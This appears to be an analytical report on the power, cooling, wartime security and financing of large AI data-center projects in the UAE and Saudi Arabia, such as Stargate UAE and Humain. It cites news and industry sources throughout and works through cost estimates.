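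The UAE's energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, called the growth in demand from data centers "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", less than two weeks after the campus was announced, according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025). He also said there were too few plans to replace old grids, and that countries that neglect transmission lose 20% to 30% of their supply. He was addressing utilities in general, so those losses are not an estimate for Abu Dhabi. But a new power station is of little use to a data center without lines and substations to connect them.

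### Grid connections in Saudi Arabia

For Humain, power lines matter even more than power stations. Christopher Gooding, an energy analyst writing in MEES in February 2026, argues that the usual limit is delivering power to a particular site. Operators need land for the lines, bigger substations, and enough spare equipment that the failure of one line or transformer does not cut off the customer. This work takes time, and AI companies rarely mention it when they announce a campus.

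Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on its power system. Gooding reports that the Saudi Electricity Company disclosed 74 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of capital spending in its results for the first nine months of 2025, with around 60% going to the grid. Since late 2024 the kingdom has also put battery projects with 20 gigawatt-hours of storage out to tender, according to Hundt and colleagues. That much storage could run Humain's 2030 target of 1.9 gigawatts of computers for about ten hours, though the whole country will share the batteries.

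Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, reports that data centers may require another 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Saudi Arabia's national target is 3 gigawatts of data centers by then, about 2.5 more than it has now. The lower estimate would therefore only match the new data centers, leaving no reserve for breakdowns or hot afternoons, so a figure nearer the top of the range seems more prudent.

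Gooding named the opening of Humain's first two 100-megawatt sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, as a signal to watch in 2026. Neither has opened on time, but this is weak evidence of a grid problem because late chip approvals explain part of the delay. Humain has borrowed money for grid connections, which suggests that it takes the issue seriously. Oxagon will be a harder test, because the planned campus there is 15 times the size of the part now under construction.

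Gooding also proposes that utilities require data centers to cut AI training when the grid is short of power, since training can often wait a few hours. This would help most on summer afternoons, when air conditioning pushes up demand across the Gulf. It would cost the operator money, because chips, the most expensive part of the site, would sit idle.

### Cooling when the air is above 45°C

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water in a second loop, which runs outdoors through pipes cooled by fans. This works only while the water is hotter than the air. If the water comes out at 50°C, fans are enough when the air is at 30°C, but when the air reaches 45°C the difference is too small to remove much heat, and the operator needs chillers, which work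 like refrigerators.

Chillers need more power to keep a hall colder. In a typical air-cooled hall, according to slides by the equipment maker Danfoss hosted by the UN's environment program, the refrigerant takes in heat at 5°C and releases it at 40°C. To release heat into 45°C air, it would have to be hotter, perhaps 55°C. The theoretical minimum work per unit of heat is the gap between the two temperatures divided by the colder one, in kelvin. From 5°C to 55°C that is 18%, or 180 megawatts for a gigawatt of heat. Liquid cooling tolerates warmer water, and if the refrigerant takes in heat at 30°C instead, the minimum falls to about 80 megawatts. Real chillers need considerably more in both cases, but the saving is large.

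Operators measure a data center's energy overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by its computers, so a perfect score is 1.0.

| Sites | PUE | Basis | Overhead per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, worldwide | 1.14 | Measured, 2025 | 140 MW |
| Amazon, UAE | 1.25 | Measured, 2025 | 250 MW |
| Amazon, Bahrain | 1.33 | Measured, 2025 | 330 MW |
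| Khazna, UAE | About 1.5 | Company statement | 500 MW |

The Amazon figures come from AWS's global data and its 2026 *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* and *Bahrain Sustainability Fact Sheet*. Khazna's comes from its strategy chief, Johan Nilerud, who told Arab News in *Oil to algorithms* that the regional average was 1.8. Khazna is building Stargate UAE, but liquid cooling should make the new halls more efficient than its older ones. SemiAnalysis says cooling usually takes 60% to 80% of the overhead, which would be 150 to 200 megawatts at Amazon's UAE ratio. It also warns that PUE can make air-cooled sites look more efficient than they are, because the power used by fans inside the servers counts as computing.

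Amazon's figures are annual averages, but the grid has to meet peak demand. On the hottest afternoons, the chillers draw the most power just as the gas turbines produce the least. Planners who size the supply from an average PUE will therefore have too little power in July and August.

Evaporative cooling can cut that peak. Some of the water turns to vapor and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep replacing it. Oracle (2026), one of Stargate UAE's operators, contrasts this with closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same fluid. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing a gigawatt of heat this way would consume around 36,000 cubic meters a day. Desalinating that much seawater takes only about 5 megawatts, so evaporative cooling would need far less electricity than chillers, although it works poorly in the humid air of the Gulf coast.

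The objection is that water is scarce. The National (2025), citing the World Bank, reports that 11 of the world's 17 most water-stressed countries are in the Middle East and North Africa. A campus that relied on desalination would compete with households for water, and a strike on a desalination plant could shut down its computers. Nilerud says Khazna mostly uses recycled water, which avoids competing with households but makes the data centers depend on the supply of treated wastewater.

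None of this rules out gigawatt sites in the Gulf, but large-scale liquid cooling has almost no track record there. Epoch AI uses Khazna's 100-megawatt site in Ajman as a benchmark for Stargate UAE. According to Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, the site should be the first liquid-cooled AI data center in the region to be certified. The certificate covers the design, and a full summer of operation would be a much better test.

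### The attacks of 2026

The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage and power loss, and said water from the fire-suppression systems had caused more damage (Fortune, 2026).

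Cloud companies normally keep copies of customers' data and software in several buildings, so that one can fail without interrupting the service. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed when the drones damaged several sites at once. Amazon urged customers to move their work elsewhere and said repairs would take months, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

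In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. A conditional ceasefire on April 8 stopped the fighting for several weeks, but Iran resumed its strikes on the UAE in May, The National (2026) reported.

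On May 17 a drone set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant. Radiation levels stayed normal, but one reactor lost its outside power supply and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). An attacker can therefore threaten a data center's electricity without hitting the data center itself.

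In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Arabic. Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again around the start of September. Khazna said at the time that it still planned to open the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and had seen no drop in customer demand.

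Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. "We will harden what needs hardening," Ambassador Al Otaiba said in May, according to Hussain's *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech 'bridge'*. On September 11, Reuters, citing six unnamed people, described a redesign that would protect the first gigawatt where it stands and probably disperse the other four gigawatts. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also include interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

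G42 neither confirmed nor denied this. It said the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security standards expected of such infrastructure, which is compatible with a major redesign. The Reuters account is credible because its sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final, or how it would affect costs and dates.

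Strong walls would protect the chips, which are probably most of a full building's value. Published estimates put Stargate UAE at $30 billion to $38 billion, or $3 billion to $3.8 billion for each of its ten 100-megawatt buildings when full. But the equipment that releases the heat has to stay in the open air, even if the halls are underground, so a drone could still shut a building down by wrecking its coolers or its substation. Those would cost much less to replace than the chips, so hardening a building is better at limiting the financial loss than at keeping the service running.

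Spreading out the remaining 4 gigawatts would make it harder to disable everything in one attack, but it would cost more because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and air defense. Customers training one very large model across several sites would need fast links between them, while the distance would barely affect customers running finished models. Saudi Arabia's sites are already somewhat spread out. Dammam is on the Gulf near Bahrain, while Oxagon is on the Red Sea, much farther from Iran.

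There is little evidence of how much the attacks have cost. Amazon waived its customers' charges for March at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to openclaweco, a weak source because it reposts news. That estimate doesn't include repairs or the later months. Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war damage, so owners have to buy special cover or bear the risk themselves. At Stargate UAE, much of that risk would fall on G42 if it owns the chips, as Epoch AI believes.

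The larger problem may be caution among foreign partners. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for the buildings and the power, but that the projects could end up without servers unless Western cloud companies make long-term commitments. Amazon has kept investing despite its losses, and recently promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. OpenAI has scaled back other Stargate sites abroad, though it says its work in the UAE is going well. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-center operators in the region, sees no retreat by local investors. He says some foreign investors are carrying on much as before, while others prefer to wait.

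## Is there enough money behind the plans?

Epoch AI estimates that the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion, including chips, or about $38 million per megawatt. Humain's Tareq Amin quotes an industry average of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which appears to cover only the data center. Chips account for most of the difference, so they make up roughly 70% of the total cost.

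The table below applies both rates to the Gulf's targets. Applying Epoch AI's figure to Saudi Arabia is an assumption, since labor, land and the choice of chips may all differ there.

| Capacity | Data center only | With chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | $2.3 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | $11.5 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Humain, 1.9 GW | $22 billion | $72 billion |
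| Humain, 3 GW | $35 billion | $114 billion |
| UAE-US AI Campus, 5 GW | $58 billion | $190 billion |
| Humain, 6 GW | $69 billion | $227 billion |

Using Reuters' figure of $30 billion for Stargate UAE would lower the values in the right-hand column by about a fifth, and hardening the sites against attack would raise them.

Amin puts Humain's total at about $77 billion for 6.6 gigawatts, or $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, the total almost certainly excludes the chips, which would add more than $170 billion. Humain doesn't have to buy chips where tenants bring their own, but it also sells cloud computing on chips it owns, and it has to fund those in full.

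### What Humain has raised

Aramco, the Saudi national oil company, now owns 49% of Humain, and PIF has kept 51%. The two companies announced on November 1 that the deal had closed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). They had agreed on "a significant minority stake" a year earlier. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), which reproduces their joint statement.

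The same statement gives Humain a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030, up from the 1.9 gigawatts it was working toward in September. This raises the estimated cost, including chips, from $72 billion to $114 billion. Aramco's cash would pay for about 70 megawatts.

| Source of money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion | Deal closed, cash due during 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund loans | Up to $667 million | Signed in November |
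| Rest of the infrastructure fund's January offer | Up to $533 million | Non-binding |
| Data-center investment fund | $2.5 billion | Humain is seeking investors |
| AirTrunk partnership | About $3 billion at first | Announced in October 2025 |
| Stock-market listing | Unknown | Planned by 2029 |

The loans come from the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state-backed lender. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) calls them the first transactions in a lending program for AI data centers. One loan, of up to $293 million, is for the chips in about 25 megawatts of capacity. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt.

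The chip loan probably covers less than half the price of the chips. It works out at about $12 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate implies about $26 million. Humain would need another $370 million for the same 25 megawatts, unless it is buying much cheaper hardware.

The larger grid loan is weak evidence that Humain can pay for what it plans to connect, because the loan for a gigawatt's connections equals about 1% of the full cost of a gigawatt, including chips. Nexithon Technologies reads the loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips, but the low cost of grid equipment is a simpler explanation. Preparing the grid early is sensible, since lines take years to build.

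Both loans came from an offer Infra made in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Zawya reported non-binding terms of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts. The November loans use more than half of that money, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the capacity. At Epoch AI's rate, 250 megawatts with chips would cost about $9.5 billion, so other lenders or shareholders would have to provide most of the money.

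Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026) reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The fund would help finance 250 megawatts of data centers that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, and the capacity could eventually reach a gigawatt. For the first 250 megawatts, $2.5 billion is $10 million per megawatt, close to the cost of the buildings alone. The fund could also be combined with loans. If lenders supplied 70% of the total, it would exceed $8 billion, nearly enough for the chips as well.

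Humain could get more foreign money through AirTrunk, a data-center developer owned by the American private equity firm Blackstone and Canada's national pension fund manager. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) describes AirTrunk's partnership with Humain to finance, build and run data centers across Saudi Arabia. Amin expected the partnership to grow and perhaps to include other investors, such as BlackRock.

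Only Aramco's cash and the Infra loans are firm. Together they come to about $3.3 billion, or 3% of the cost of 3 gigawatts including chips. Adding the other amounts in the table brings the total to $9.3 billion, or 8%. If tenants supplied all the chips, $9.3 billion would cover about a quarter of the remaining cost. These totals are a minimum, because PIF has not disclosed how much it has put into Humain itself. All the firm money comes from a company or fund that the Saudi state controls.

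### Why a $900 billion fund can be short of cash

Humain's 2030 target would cost $114 billion, about an eighth of PIF's assets, but most of those assets are hard to turn into cash. About four-fifths of PIF's portfolio is in Saudi Arabia, much of it in large stakes in Saudi companies and in unfinished developments such as Neom, the new region on the Red Sea that includes Oxagon. These developments need more money before they can return any. PIF could sell shares in its listed companies, but selling billions of dollars' worth at once on the Riyadh exchange would push down their price.

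PIF's income is a better guide to what it can afford. Its 2024 accounts show a net profit of about $7 billion, less than 1% of its assets. If Humain spent the $114 billion evenly from 2027 to 2030, it would need more than $28 billion a year, about four times PIF's 2024 profit and about half of the $57 billion PIF invested in all its priority industries in 2024.

A sovereign fund can also ask its government for money, but the Saudi government is borrowing too. In its 2026 budget, approved before the war with Iran, the government planned a deficit of 165 billion riyals (about $44 billion). Any money it gave PIF would add to that deficit or come out of other spending.

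PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 reflects this pressure. PIF and Aramco's joint statement describes a plan to give private investors a bigger role and help Saudi companies become competitive abroad. According to Kurt Davis Jr. of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, who spoke to Hancock, PIF has told the companies it owns to "reduce their draw on the sovereign".

Davis sees Humain's planned listing mainly as financial discipline. Shareholders' money never has to be repaid, and a listed company must publish audited accounts, which makes lenders more willing to offer good terms. In his view, Humain is doing what data-center companies everywhere do, using other people's money for buildings that tenants have already agreed to rent. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI supports him, since a company desperate for cash would hardly have spent more on xAI than Aramco is now putting into Humain.

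The argument that money will fall short is based on the sums involved and on who has paid so far. Aramco's investment eases the burden on PIF, but it does little for the Saudi state as a whole, because the state owns most of Aramco and relies on its dividends. Bloomberg's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) reports that Aramco and the Emirati oil company Adnoc are both using oil money to meet their national AI companies' growing need for capital.

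Both readings are probably right. PIF could pay for the first few hundred megawatts by itself, but three gigawatts would take up so much of its annual spending that it would need outside money. Davis also points out that a listing in 2029 would sell shares to the public in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still to come. The listing would do little to help meet a 2030 target, because a data center financed in 2029 would probably open after the deadline.

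Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an American advisory firm, told Hancock that Humain and G42 want American investors partly to protect their access to chips. If he is right, the search for partners would continue even if oil prices rose and PIF had cash to spare.

### Abu Dhabi's money

If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI expects, the first 200 megawatts will cost it about $7.6 billion. G42 has not disclosed how it will divide that between its own money, loans and any advance payments from OpenAI. It has rich backers and is considering raising billions of dollars from outside.

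MGX has the largest pool of Emirati money for AI. Mubadala and G42 founded the firm in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. On July 1, 2026, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, $4 billion more than its target. CNBC called the fund one of the biggest AI investment funds ever closed, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*.

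Much of that money belongs to outside investors. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) quotes MGX as saying it came from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Semafor reports that they included sovereign funds in the region. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* describes a change of role for Abu Dhabi, which has long invested its oil wealth abroad and is now raising money from others. These investors want the best return available anywhere and have no particular reason to prefer a data center in Abu Dhabi.

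MGX's investments so far support this. About 70% of its capital goes to North America, PYMNTS reports, and the UAE shares the rest with Western Europe and parts of Asia. According to UAE Preferred's *UAE's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Anchored in US AI Ecosystem*, published on a promotional site, MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. MGX expects to spend as much as $10 billion a year from the new fund. If it keeps to the 70% share, at most $3 billion a year will be left for the rest of the world. Even if all of that went to the UAE, it would pay for only about 80 megawatts a year.

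Most of the investments MGX has announced are in companies abroad. *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that MGX joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI in January, then co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February and a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March. Those totals include other investors' money. MGX also invests in data centers, but largely outside the Gulf. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, and promised another $5 billion to expand it, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). In France, MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of data center capacity with the AI company Mistral and Bpifrance, the state investment bank.

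These bets have paid off on paper. After Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, MGX told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion, Varghese reports. The gain is more than half the cost of Stargate UAE's gigawatt. But MGX would have to sell shares to spend it, any outside investors in the stake would take their portion, and the share price could fall before it sells.

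Abu Dhabi's official figures make the pool look larger still. Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial center, reported more than $100 billion of "AI-focused capital" in September. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, found that the announcement describes the money as deployed in one place and as held in another, so some or all of it may already be spent. About half of the total is MGX's $49 billion, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

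The state wealth behind G42 and MGX matters more than the funds they have announced. Mubadala has $385 billion, and outside estimates put the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, at around $1 trillion. Together that is roughly $280 billion per gigawatt for the 5-gigawatt campus. PIF's $900 billion comes to $300 billion per gigawatt for the 2030 target, but only $150 billion per gigawatt for the 6 gigawatts planned by 2034.

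The comparison understates Abu Dhabi's advantage because its wealth is easier to use. The Investment Authority holds mainly foreign assets, including shares and bonds that it can sell within days, whereas PIF's money is mostly tied up in Saudi Arabia. Abu Dhabi could pay for the whole $190 billion campus with about 14% of its two funds' assets. But the Investment Authority's job is to save for the emirate's future, and its wealth will help the campus only if the ruling family chooses to spend it that way.

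### The pledges to the United States

Both governments have also promised large sums to the United States. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, which is about as much as Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority own between them. That is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the country's annual economic output of roughly $540 billion. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in 2025 and raised that to nearly $1 trillion that November, which is more than all of PIF's assets.

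Neither country can pay such sums out of income. They could get closer by moving existing savings, for example by selling European shares to buy American ones, or by counting borrowed money, their partners' contributions and purchases of American goods. The White House included about $142 billion of arms sales in the original Saudi total, although arms purchases are not investments in the United States.

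American officials have sometimes described these investments loosely. The July export rule, published in the Federal Register, puts Emirati "foreign direct investment" in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps the official US count, defines direct investment as owning at least 10% of a business. By its figures, Japan was the largest direct investor at the end of 2024, with about $800 billion, while the UAE had tens of billions.

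The export rule's figure is therefore wrong if it means direct investment. It might be about right for everything Emirati investors own in the United States, including small shareholdings and government bonds. In that case, most of the trillion was there before the 2025 pledge, so the figure is little evidence of whether the UAE is keeping its promise.

Saudi Arabia's record gives another reason for doubt. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2017, the White House announced $110 billion of Saudi arms purchases, which could grow to $350 billion over ten years. By October 2018 the kingdom had signed for $14.5 billion. The announced total was a poor forecast of what Saudi Arabia would buy soon, though the kingdom hadn't broken a promise, since arms deals take years to negotiate.

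The UAE has a more specific obligation for AI, because its chip agreement with Washington reportedly requires it to invest a dollar in American data centers for every dollar it invests in data centers at home. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would then require $76 billion in total, half of it in the United States, and the full campus about $380 billion. The American half should earn a return, but the UAE has to find the money for both halves at about the same time. If MGX alone did the matching, by investing $7 billion a year in North America, it would need more than five years to match one gigawatt.

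None of the money pledged to the United States will pay for data centers in the Gulf. It can help indirectly, by keeping the US government willing to allow chip exports and by giving Gulf investors a stake in the companies they hope to have as tenants. But it also competes with the Gulf projects for funding, because MGX can't spend the same money on expanding Aligned in the United States and on the later data halls in Abu Dhabi.

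Humain is trying to get around this conflict. It is planning a global venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which Amin says could launch by the end of 2026. Hancock reports that Amin has also said Humain will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. That could bring in customers, but a company could meet the condition by staffing an office in Riyadh without renting any computing.
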